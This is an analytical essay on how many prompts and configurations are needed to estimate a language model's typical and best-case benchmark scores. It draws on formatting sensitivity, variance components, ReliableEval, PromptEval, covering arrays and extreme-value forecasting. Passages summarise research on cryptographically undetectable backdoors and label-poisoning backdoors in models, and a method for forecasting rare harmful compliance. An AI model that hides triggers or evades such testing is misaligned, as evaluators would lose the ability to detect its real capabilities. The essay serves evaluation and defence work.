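*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) suggests why prompts with similar meanings can produce different outputs. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, the distance between the internal representations of prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. To a first approximation, the change in the log-probability of the next token is at most this distance multiplied by the output's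 sensitivity to the representation. That sensitivity is lower in later layers, which offsets some of the growth, but the resulting upper limit is still too loose to be useful. When the researchers forced the distance to zero at one layer, the model became less sensitive to wording, so the distance is at least part of the cause.

*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) is more reassuring about typical cases. Small edits and paraphrases changed next-token probabilities only modestly. The researchers also measured how much the expected quality of the rest of the answer changed for a given shift in those probabilities. The fitted slope was about 0.04, but in one case in twenty the ratio was above about 1.5, nearly 40 times the slope. An upper bound has to hold for the most sensitive case, so it would have to be above 1.5.

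*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the output scores of 50 open models into contributions from combinations of input words. Small changes to the prompt could greatly alter these contributions even when the answer stayed the same, so a model that gives the same answer to two wordings may still be close to changing it. Larger models were less sensitive on this measure, so a limit might be easier to establish for them, but the paper does not establish one.

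### A million formats

A prompt also has far more independent parts than a viewing direction, which needs only two angles. If a prompt has 20 formatting choices with two options each, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible formats. Testing each on 250 questions would require about 262 million answers, even with the instructions' wording and the scaffold held fixed. Ten more two-way choices would multiply that number by 1,024.

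The radar problem would also be hopeless if the engineer had to measure every angle separately. The band limit reduces the number of unknowns, and two-way choices have a similar mathematical structure. Let x_i be +1 or −1 depending on the option chosen for feature i. Any score can then be written as

S(x) = Σ θ_A · Π x_i

where the sum runs over every set A of features, and the product runs over the features in A. A set with one feature gives that feature's separate effect, and a set with two gives the interaction between them. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 coefficients, as many as there are formats.

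If no interaction involves more than d features, far fewer coefficients remain. *Tight $L_\infty$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026) gives the number for n features as

D = C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

For n = 20 and d = 2, D is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211. Without measurement noise, the scores on 211 well-chosen formats would determine the scores on all the others. If interactions did stop at pairs, that limit would act as a band limit for prompts.

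There is some evidence that large interactions usually involve few parts of the input. *SPEX* (2025) and *ProxySPEX* (2025) study how a model's output changes when researchers mask some of the words in its input. A small number of coefficients, mostly for small sets of words, explains most of the variation. Masking differs from rewording, though, and both papers mainly examine the output for one input at a time, not a benchmark score.

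A formula can also fit the scores well on average and still miss the best one. Suppose a model scores 100% under exactly one of the 1,048,576 formats and zero under all the others. A formula that predicts zero everywhere has a mean squared error of less than one in a million, yet it misses the one format where the model succeeds. In the exact formula, every coefficient has the same size, 1/1,048,576, including the one for the interaction of all 20 features. Dropping the complicated interactions therefore removes nearly all of the peak while leaving the average fit almost perfect.

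Another problem is that scaffolds, like hints and worked examples, can supply an ability as well as reveal one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that can add but can't multiply until the prompt explains how to do it by repeated addition. The explanation changes the system being tested, even though the model's weights stay the same. This is like bolting another reflector onto an aircraft, so that the limit calculated from its old size no longer applies.

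### A test on small edits

Sclar and colleagues tested whether scores rise or fall steadily as the format changes. They built chains of three formats, each differing from the one before by a small edit, such as a different separator or different capitalization. If scores do change steadily, the middle format should usually score between the other two.

They used 24 tasks, 13 of them multiple-choice, with 300 chains each, and measured each format's accuracy on 250 examples. The score moved in one direction along 32.4% of the chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the rest. Three different scores can come in six orders, two of which steadily rise or fall, so chance would give 33.3%. If the chains are independent, the standard errors are about 0.8 percentage points for both the 3,900 multiple-choice chains and the 3,300 others, so neither result differs detectably from chance.

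Sclar and colleagues conclude that searching by small edits may work poorly, since an improvement after one edit does not show which edit to try next. In radar, by contrast, the echo rises and falls smoothly if the steps in angle are small enough.

However, the test does not show that neighbouring formats have unrelated scores. Three neighbours might score 70%, 72% and 71%, while formats further away score around 40%. The chain fails the test because the middle score is the highest, yet any of the three scores would be a good estimate of the other two. The test compares only the order of scores within a chain, not how close they are. Measurement error also pushes the result toward one third. With 250 examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, which is enough to change the order when the true differences are small.

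Some single edits did have large effects, but part of this sensitivity came from the scoring method. When Sclar and colleagues required an exact match to the answer text, 24% of single edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points. When they instead checked which of the allowed answers the model rated most probable, 11% did. The scoring method could even reverse an edit's effect. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% under the probability method but lowered it from 61% to 33% under exact matching.

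The effect of one formatting choice also depended on the others. Across 500 formats for each of 31 tasks, capitalization alone almost never predicted accuracy. The separator between a label and its text predicted it better, but made a clear difference in only 22% of tasks. Adding up the separate effects would therefore have predicted the scores poorly.

Model rankings partly carried over between formats. For the two pairs of models that the paper reports, when one model beat the other by at least two points under one format, the order reversed by at least two points under a different format only about 14% of the time. Format rankings carried over much less between models. If one model did better with format A than with format B, a second model did too in 56% to 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Testing two models with a few formats therefore gives an evaluator some information about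 their ranking, but very little about which format will suit the next model.

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) found that a model's successes on different questions can also be correlated. This correlation helps an evaluator estimate an average from fewer questions, but it does not limit how much the model's performance can change when someone rewords them.

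These results for formats come from older models, and newer models' scores vary much less with layout. That makes a typical score easier to estimate, but it does not supply the missing limit, because a model that scores almost the same across the tested formats could still behave differently under an untested one.

### Tested configurations as an inner hull

Another approach, which Liu (2026) develops in *LLM Capability Limits*, is to describe a model's capability as a geometric shape and bound it from inside and outside. Each way of using the model within a fixed budget gives a decision rule, which assigns a probability to each possible action on each task. Each decision rule is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the model's capability is the set of all points it can reach.

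The configurations an evaluator has tested give some of those points. The evaluator can also choose between these configurations at random, which adds every weighted average of their points. These points and averages form the inner hull, and the model can certainly achieve everything inside it.

Suppose there are two tasks, and configuration A always solves the first but never the second, while configuration B does the reverse. Their success rates are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the inner hull is the line segment between them. A scaffold that recognises the task and picks the right configuration would reach (1, 1), which lies outside the hull. Like the highest echo measured so far, the hull is a lower bound, and it can fall well short of what the same configurations achieve in combination.

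To get an upper bound, Liu adds probes. Each probe is a scoring rule for the tasks, and the evaluator finds the best result the model can achieve under it. This result rules out every point that would score higher. With enough probes, the remaining outer shape closely surrounds the true one. If the inner and outer shapes nearly coincide, the evaluator can also bound the model's best result under untried scoring rules.

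This would answer the evaluator's question, but the conditions are demanding. The list of tasks and possible actions must be finite, and the evaluator must measure each result on fresh, randomly drawn tasks. With n tasks and a actions, the sufficient number of probes in Liu's bound is

m ≤ (1 + 8R/δ)^(n(a−1)), where R = √(n(1 − 1/a))

and δ is the permitted distance between the outer shape and the true one. For just ten tasks with two actions each and δ = 0.1, this is about 3.5 × 10²². Fewer probes may be enough in practice, but Liu also proves a lower bound that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In this example, halving a small δ multiplies that lower bound by about 23.

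The most serious condition is that the evaluator must already have found a nearly optimal configuration for every probe. If the ten tasks are equally common and δ is 0.1, the configuration for each must score within 0.25 percentage points of the best possible result. That requires a bound on the elicitation gap, which the evaluator lacks. Liu's result shows how to combine certified bounds on individual probes into a bound on everything else, but the evaluator must get the individual bounds some other way.

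Liu also considers open-ended use, where the tasks do not come from a short list. After m probes, the worst-case error for a model with two possible actions is half the combined probability of all tasks outside the m most common. If the hundred most common tasks make up 80% of use, a hundred probes leave a worst-case error of 0.1. If no exact task has a positive probability of recurring, the error stays at 0.5 however many probes the evaluator runs.

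That is the worst case, in which a model's behaviour on one task may be unrelated to its behaviour on another. Real models are more regular, so a finite test can still be informative. An evaluator who wanted a guarantee would have to specify how regular the model is, as the band limit does for a radar target.

### Narrow peaks

Radar also has very narrow peaks, such as the huge echo of a flat plate that faces the radar directly. The echo of a square plate with sides of length a disappears when the plate turns by λ/(2a), according to Gates's formula in *Radar Cross-Section of Warships*. For a one-metre side at 15 GHz, this is 0.01 radians, or 0.57°.

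An engineer who looked at the plate from a few random directions would almost certainly miss the peak. A grid of angles would not miss it, because the plate's size determines both how narrow the peak is and how fine the grid has to be. A larger plate also gives a higher peak by concentrating the reflected energy into a narrower beam.

No such link holds for a model's score. A model could in principle fail under every ordinary prompt and succeed fully whenever the prompt contains one random string. If the string had 128 random bits, each guess would have a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, and the failures wouldn't show whether the next guess was any closer.

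Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that someone who trains a model can hide a trigger this well. Their theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. Under this assumption, for every training procedure there is a way to produce a model with two properties:

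- Anyone who holds a secret key can slightly alter any input so that the model changes its answer.
- No efficient tester without the key can distinguish the altered model from the original by querying it. The tester cannot find even one input on which the two give different answers.

"Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every possible input would eventually reveal the trigger but would take far too long. The theorem also guarantees that seeing some triggered inputs does not help an outsider produce new ones.

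No amount of ordinary prompting can therefore rule out every hidden ability in a model of unknown origin. The theorem is about classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, not the scores of language models on long tasks. But a language model also either solves a task or doesn't, so the same concern plausibly applies.

The result shows only that a dishonest trainer can plant such a trigger, not that ordinary training produces one or that any existing model contains one. It covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who can inspect the model's weights may notice that something was planted, though Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, under other cryptographic assumptions, that a trigger can be hidden even from such an inspection in certain simple kinds of network. A user can sometimes disable a trigger without finding it by adding random noise to each input and averaging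 the outputs. This works only if the noise is large compared with the change that sets off the trigger.

The theorem also matters less for outside attackers who lack the key, because if testing cannot find a trigger, they cannot find it or use it either. The danger comes from the person who planted the trigger and anyone who obtains the key.

How the trigger got into the model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Any training procedure that teaches the model to recognise the trigger from those examples must be able to learn the rule behind it, so a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters,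 Kaneko found no trigger that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender. This result does not cover Goldwasser's triggers, which do not depend on labels. The defender also needs representative examples of inputs that set off the trigger, which an evaluator who has never seen it fire does not have.

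## How many configurations does it take to estimate a typical score?

A rarely used prompt barely affects the typical score, even if the model does very well with it. This makes the average much easier to estimate than the maximum. A score lies between 0 and 100%, so its standard deviation across prompts cannot exceed 50 points. About 2,400 prompts drawn independently at random would therefore give the average to within 2 points 95% of the time, however erratically scores varied between prompts. Real scores vary much less, so a much smaller sample is usually enough.

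The typical score depends on the distribution from which the prompts are drawn. Suppose a model scores 80% with carefully written prompts and 50% with hasty ones. Its typical score is 77% in an office where nine prompts in ten are careful, and 53% in one where nine in ten are hasty. More testing cannot show which figure is right, because that depends on who will use the model. A company can draw prompts from a log of its staff's requests. Without such a log, an evaluator may treat every rewording as equally likely, as *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) does. This is convenient, but real users may prefer some wordings to others.

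### Where the variance comes from

Suppose an evaluator draws n configurations and m tasks at random and runs every configuration r times on every task. The variance of the average score is then

Var = σ_c²/n + σ_t²/m + σ_ct²/(nm) + σ_e²/(nmr)

- σ_c² is the variance between configurations, since some prompts work better than others across the whole test.
- σ_t² is the variance between tasks, since some are harder.
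- σ_ct² is the interaction, which is large when a prompt helps on some tasks and hurts on others.
- σ_e² is the variance between repeated attempts at one task under one configuration.

This approach comes from educational testing, where it is called generalizability theory. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies it to AI tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer formula with terms for temperature and the model that judges the answers. It counts a change of scaffold as a change of prompt.

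If scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 5 points and the other terms are negligible, the 95% interval for n independent prompts is ±1.96 × 5/√n points. An interval of ±2 points requires n = (1.96 × 5/2)², or about 25 prompts. With one prompt the interval is ±9.8 points, and adding tasks does not narrow it, because the first term does not depend on the number of tasks, m.

An evaluator can use 25 prompts without doing 25 times as many runs by giving each prompt a different share of the tasks. In the table, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the assumed variances are 0.0025 for prompts (a standard deviation of 5 percentage points), 0.12 for tasks, 0.05 for the interaction between prompts and tasks, and 0.0675 for repeated attempts. The last column leaves out σ_t²/m, which is appropriate when these are the only tasks of interest and not a sample of a wider class.

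| Design | Runs | Standard deviation, tasks are a sample | Standard deviation, tasks are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 500 tasks | 500 | 5.5 points | 5.2 points |
| 1 prompt, 5,000 tasks | 5,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 25 prompts, 20 different tasks each | 500 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 25 prompts, all 500 tasks each | 12,500 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Spreading 25 prompts over the 500 tasks more than halves the error without adding runs. But 20 tasks per prompt are too few to show which prompts are better.

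### How large the parts are

In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average, and all the terms involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, so the standard deviation across prompts was between 0.6 and 0.8 points. With a spread that small, one prompt is enough for an interval of ±2 points. But four prompts give only a rough estimate of the spread. Messing also required all four to use the same answer format, reasoning level and scoring method, which are among the choices that can change a score most.

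Messing also compared ways of using a fixed budget. One plan, based on the estimated variances, used up the available questions first and then added prompts. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of that plan. Asking each question once with one prompt gave about twice its error at larger budgets.

The spreads that Lior and colleagues report are often larger. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on MMLU, SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond. The published variances imply a median standard deviation of 1.7 points across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and a maximum of 7.1. An interval of ±2 points would require 3 prompts in the median case and 49 in the worst. Some of the SimpleQA variation comes from the choice of questions, because they also drew a new set of 1,000 questions, out of about 4,000, for each prompt. Changing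 the questions would by itself give a score near 40% a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which is nearly all of the variation in several of the SimpleQA results.

When a language model marks the answers, the choice of judge can affect the score more than the wording of the prompt does. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Three prompts and three judges, instead of one of each, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

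Adding tasks does not always make up for having too few judges either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgments to find what share of the variation in average scores reflected real differences between AI systems. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, that share reached 75% with two judges and 30 items, or with one judge and 77 items. With one judge, no number of items could raise it to 80%, because some judges favour particular systems and extra items do not average this out. One judge was enough when judges compared two answers instead of giving each a mark, although the answer shown first had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points.

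### Repeated attempts

Repeats usually matter least for an average, because averaging divides σ_e² by the total number of runs. They matter much more when judging a single task. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-4o 41 data science questions 100 times each. On hard questions about supervised learning, complete successes and failures were about equally common, so one run was little more informative than a coin toss. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether small models refuse harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply agreed with the result from many samples 90.3% of the time at temperature 1, compared with 98.7% at temperature 0.

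*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives a rule for choosing the number of repeats, K. The evaluator runs 100 tasks ten times each, then calculates the average variance within a task and the variance between task averages. K is large enough when the within-task variance divided by K is much smaller than the between-task variance. With one prompt and the variances assumed in the table, the within-task variance is 0.0675 and the between-task variance is 0.17, so four repeats bring the ratio down to a tenth. However, if unused tasks or prompts are available, running one of them reduces the error more than a repeat does.

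*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposal for software engineering research, has the evaluator start with a few runs and continue until the estimate is as precise as required or the money runs out.

### Fifty paraphrases that are worth three

The 25-prompt calculation assumes the prompts are independent. Paraphrases of one original prompt usually are not, because they share its strengths and weaknesses. If the original asks for step-by-step reasoning, all its paraphrases will too.

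Suppose the scores of any two prompts have correlation ρ. The average of n scores then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff, the variance for n_eff independent prompts, gives the effective number of configurations:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fifty paraphrases with a correlation ρ of 0.3 are equivalent to 50/15.7, or about 3.2, independent prompts. As the number of paraphrases grows, the equivalent number of independent prompts approaches 1/ρ, so even a million paraphrases would be equivalent to only about 3.3. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval for the typical score would never be narrower than ±5.4 points.

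Adding new original prompts helps much more than adding paraphrases. If scores are correlated only between paraphrases of the same original, ten paraphrases of each of five originals give as much information as 13.5 independent prompts, while fifty separate originals give as much as fifty.

Radar looks taken closer together than the decorrelation angle are correlated in the same way. Sjöberg's hundred pulses are an extreme case, with ρ close to 1. For prompts, an evaluator has to estimate ρ from the scores, which requires several originals.

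*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models learn during training, shows the difficulty. Its prompts share a few sentence templates, so the researchers used a nested bootstrap. They drew templates at random with replacement, then drew items within each one, and measured how much the result varied across ten thousand such samples. But some experiments had only three templates, which give only ten distinct combinations when drawn this way. The researchers therefore also report intervals that ignore the shared templates, and do not rely on either kind alone.

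Paraphrases can also be correlated because they share a writer. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, follows ReliableEval's approach and uses up to ten versions of each of its 222 questions, for a total of 2,131 prompts. One model, Qwen3 14B, wrote all but three of them. If its style suits some of the tested models better than others, adding more of its paraphrases will not average out the effect.

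### ReliableEval

ReliableEval estimates how many prompts a stable average needs. It has four steps:

1. The evaluator chooses a margin of error ε and a permitted failure rate δ. Lior and colleagues suggest one percentage point and 10%.
2. The evaluator defines the set of equivalent prompts. For multiple-choice tests, Lior and colleagues varied the instructions, the order of the answers, their labels (letters, numbers or Roman numerals) and the separators between them.
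3. A reference model, preferably a cheap one, answers the test under N = 100 randomly chosen prompts. For each n from 1 to N, the evaluator takes many subsets of n prompts and records how far each subset's average is from the average of all 100. The required number, n*, is the smallest n for which 95% of these differences are within ε. The same condition applies to the variance.
4. The evaluator runs every model on n* random prompts and reports the distribution of scores, including the mean and variance.

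The number of prompts needed varied with both the model and the benchmark. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B needed more than Llama-3.3-70B, so an evaluator could find the number for the small model and safely use it for the large one. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so someone who chose the prompt after seeing the scores could change which model appeared to win. Testing each commercial or open model through an online service cost between $60 and $420.

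The third step can make n* too small because it treats the average over 100 prompts as the true average. As n approaches 100, the subset becomes the whole set, so the difference between their averages falls to zero whether or not 100 prompts are enough. With a standard deviation of 5 points, an interval of ±1 requires 96 independent prompts, but the procedure would give about 49. At 7.1 points, it would give 67 instead of 196. The error is small when scores vary little. At 1.7 points, the procedure would give 11 instead of 12.

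*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a similar mistake in its own analysis. The researchers had defined a result as stable once the running average stayed close to the final average, a condition that the last run always meets. With only two to five runs per case, 48 of 98 cases counted as stable only for this reason.

The suggested margin, 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, is also too loose for the variance. The highest variance that Lior and colleagues report is 0.0051, so a guess of zero would be within the margin in every case.

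### PromptEval

ReliableEval runs the full test under each prompt it uses. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which runs each prompt on only a few questions and predicts the results for the rest. With 100 prompts and 250 questions, the evaluator might run 400 of the 25,000 possible prompt-question pairs.

The evaluator first selects the runs so that every prompt gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of prompts. Next comes a statistical model in which prompt i has a quality θ_i, question j has a difficulty β_j, and the probability of a correct answer is

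p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − β_j)))

If the quality exceeds the difficulty by 1, for example, the probability is 73%. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with prompts in place of students. The evaluator finds the values of θ and β that best fit the observed answers and estimates the score of each prompt as

Ŝ_i = (observed correct answers + sum of p_ij over the questions not asked) / number of questions

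Sorting the 100 estimates gives the whole distribution, including its median and percentiles.

PromptEval improves on raw scores by combining results across prompts. With four answers per prompt, a raw score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and a prompt that happened to get four easy questions looks better than it is. PromptEval uses results from the other prompts to estimate how easy those questions are and adjusts the score accordingly. More advanced versions also use the text of each prompt, through its embedding or features such as line breaks and colons, so that results from one prompt can improve the estimates for similar ones.

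Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on data from MMLU and two other collections of language tasks, with 100 to 259 prompts per task. All versions of the method estimated the distribution much better than raw averages. Two hundred runs, less than 1% of the total on MMLU, usually gave an accurate median, but the highest and lowest percentiles needed more. Across the full MMLU test, the number of runs in two ordinary single-prompt evaluations was enough to estimate the percentiles over 100 prompts accurately.

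In the full data, the 15 open models' scores averaged over all 57 MMLU subjects varied relatively little between prompts, but within a single subject the best and worst prompts typically differed by about 10 points. In another experiment, the researchers tried 100 versions of the instructions to a model acting as judge, and the ranking of four tested models changed in 36% of them.

The statistical model assumes that a better prompt improves the odds on every question. Real prompts often help on some questions and hurt on others, and a few answers per prompt are too few to reveal this. These effects may largely cancel in an average over many questions. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the numbers of prompts and questions grow, but their proof assumes the statistical model is correct. The estimate also covers only the prompts in the chosen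 set. If all 100 are close paraphrases, PromptEval will accurately describe a narrow distribution that may not represent more varied prompts.

### An unstable winner

An evaluator can estimate the average score well without knowing which prompt is best. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts on five random subsets of GSM8K and of MMLU, using three open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. Every prompt got the same questions within each subset.

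On MMLU with 200 questions, the prompt rankings for Qwen2.5-7B were similar across the five subsets, with an average correlation of 0.86, but four different prompts ranked first. For Mistral-7B, a different prompt ranked first on each subset. Poor prompts were easy to identify, but the good ones scored so close together that changing the questions reordered them. With 200 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of 3.5 points, enough to hide small differences between prompts.

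Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt whose mean score minus one standard error is highest, which favours consistent prompts. In 18 comparisons on a held-out subset, this rule did better than choosing by the mean in six, worse in four and equally well in eight. Its largest gain was 8.4 points, for Qwen on GSM8K with 50 questions, but the results overall are too even to show a reliable advantage.

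When estimating a typical score, it doesn't matter which of several similar prompts scores highest, because the average includes them all. It does matter when reporting the highest score, which estimates the maximum over configurations.

### Varying several settings at once

A configuration includes many settings besides the prompt, and the effect of changing several together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model scores 40% with a short prompt and low reasoning effort, 50% if only the prompt is improved, and 50% if only the effort is raised. Adding the two gains predicts 60% for both changes together. If the model scores 80%, the other 20 points come from an interaction between the settings, which an evaluator who changes one setting at a time will miss.

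A full factorial design tests every combination of settings and so reveals every interaction between them, but the number of combinations grows quickly as settings are added. Ten settings with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, or 5.9 million runs on a test of 100 tasks.

Software testers often use a covering array instead, a much smaller set of combinations in which every pair of values appears at least once. This one covers four settings in 9 rows instead of 81:

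| Prompt | Scaffold | Effort | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | Low | 0 |
| Short | ReAct | Medium | 0.5 |
| Short | Planner | High | 1 |
| Detailed | None | Medium | 1 |
| Detailed | ReAct | High | 0 |
| Detailed | Planner | Low | 0.5 |
| With example | None | High | 0.5 |
| With example | ReAct | Low | 1 |
| With example | Planner | Medium | 0 |

In a strength-2 covering array for settings with three values each, any two columns contain all nine pairs of values. Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019) report in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* that the smallest possible array for ten such settings has 14 rows. The US standards institute, NIST, offers thousands of arrays for download, but Grömping warns in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that some are substantially larger than the best known. NIST's *Covering Array Library* (2016) notes that most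 real problems have settings with different numbers of values, which these arrays do not fit directly.

Pairwise coverage can miss effects that depend on three or more settings. Ten three-valued settings have 3,240 possible triples of values. Each row contains 120 of them, so 14 rows cover at most 1,680 and leave at least 48% untested. The same rows leave at least 82% of four-value combinations untested. If a model succeeds only with a detailed prompt, a planner and high effort together, the array may well not include that combination. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some share of the higher-order combinations, so an evaluator can at least calculate what was missed.

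Testing every pair of values at least once is also not enough to measure each pair's effect. For ten settings with three values each, the average, the separate effects and all the pairwise interactions add up to 201 numbers, and estimating them takes at least 201 different combinations. With 14 combinations, an evaluator may see that one scored badly but be unable to tell which pair was responsible.

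For estimating a typical score, a random sample of configurations is usually better than a covering array. The evaluator can draw configurations in proportion to how often people use each setting, and can estimate the error from the spread of the scores. A covering array gives each value roughly equal weight, even if only one user in a hundred would choose it. Random sampling does cover fewer pairs of values, with fourteen random combinations covering about 81% on average, compared with 100% for the array.

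## How many configurations does it take to bound the best score?

Every configuration an evaluator tries sets a lower bound on the best score. If a model solves 40% of the tasks under one prompt and scaffold, its best score is at least 40%, apart from sampling error. An upper bound is much harder to get. An evaluator who samples configurations at random can bound the share that would beat the best one found, but not how far they would beat it.

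### What random draws rule out

Suppose a share q of the configurations in a stated distribution would beat a certain score. The chance that n independent draws miss all of them is (1 − q)^n. To keep that chance at or below δ, the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q)

With δ = 0.05, this gives 59 draws for the top 5% of configurations and 299 for the top 1%. Engineers call it Wilks's rule, after the statistician Samuel Wilks.

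The rule holds however the scores are distributed. If the best of 59 random configurations scores 60%, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 5% of configurations score higher, but those could score 61% or 100%. With 299 draws the limit falls to 1%, which is still more than 10,000 of the 1,048,576 formats that 20 two-way choices allow. The draws must also be independent and come from the stated distribution, so 59 paraphrases of one prompt can only support a claim about paraphrases of that prompt.

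The same formula covers a task that the model never solves. If 60 random configurations all fail, the share that would succeed is below 4.9%, again with 95% confidence. For larger n, the limit is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. Ruling out a success rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost roughly $10 each on average, and at that price the trials would cost about $30 million for a single task.

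If an evaluator tries n configurations and an attacker tries N from the same distribution, each of the n + N is equally likely to be the best, assuming no ties and exact scores. The attacker therefore finds a better configuration than the evaluator did with probability N/(n + N). This is 50% when both try the same number. To reduce it to 5%, the evaluator has to try 19 times as many configurations as the attacker.

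### The best of many tries

If scores follow a normal distribution across configurations, the expected best score rises slowly with the number tried. The last column assumes a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Configurations tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 66.2% |
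| 10,000 | 3.85 | 69.3% |

An evaluator can conclude from a flattening curve that little remains to be found only if the normal distribution also describes the rare configurations that nobody has sampled. A scaffold that makes a whole class of tasks possible would score far above the curve, and the evaluator could not predict this from the scores of ordinary scaffolds.

The highest measured score also overestimates the best true score. Suppose 100 configurations all have a true score of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on its own random set of 100 tasks. Each measurement then has a standard error of 5 points, so the luckiest configuration will score about 62.5%. Using the same tasks for every configuration reduces the overestimate but does not remove it. The reduction comes from shared luck, since an easy set of tasks raises all the scores.

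In practice, some of the differences between configurations are real. If the true scores and the measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 100 measured scores will be about 67.7%. On average, only half of that configuration's lead over the mean is real, so its true score is about 58.9%. The evaluator should therefore retest it on new tasks and report the second result. If it scores 58.9% on 400 new tasks, the lower 95% limit is about 55%, which is a sound lower bound on the best score.

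If a model breaks into a well-secured test system and nobody gave it the answer, a single run is enough to show that it can. Repeating the test is still useful for finding out how often it succeeds.

### Forecasting the highest values

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of only three types of distribution. An evaluator who knows which type applies can use the highest scores in a small sample of configurations to predict the highest score in a much larger one.

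Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to harmful answers. A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time but comply once in a million samples. They call the chance of compliance the query's elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. If the highest scores follow the Gumbel distribution, one of the three types, then log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, for large ψ. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test sample. The best of n queries should lie near the point where S = 1/n, which gives

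ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Each time n grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by a constant factor. For example, if the most effective of 100 queries works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the most effective of 1,000 works once in ten thousand (10⁻⁴), the exponent shrinks by a third. The method then predicts about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000.

The forecasts were tested on 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. To save computation, the main experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling any answers.

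The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel method is also safer, because its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal method. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which full answers were sampled and checked for a key word, had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

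A developer can use these results to predict that a failure unseen in testing will probably appear after release, but not to set an upper bound. The method assumes that the straight line continues past the data, and with only ten points the slope depends heavily on which queries were sampled. If one query in 50,000 uses a trick that none of the first 1,000 used, the line gives no basis for predicting its success. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, whereas a determined attacker changes approach after each failure. They predicted the success of single queries, while an evaluator comparing scaffolds may have only ten scores in total.

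### More attempts than anyone has run

A similar problem arises when an evaluator has run 16 attempts per task and wants to know pass@1000, because the usual estimator works only up to the number of attempts run.

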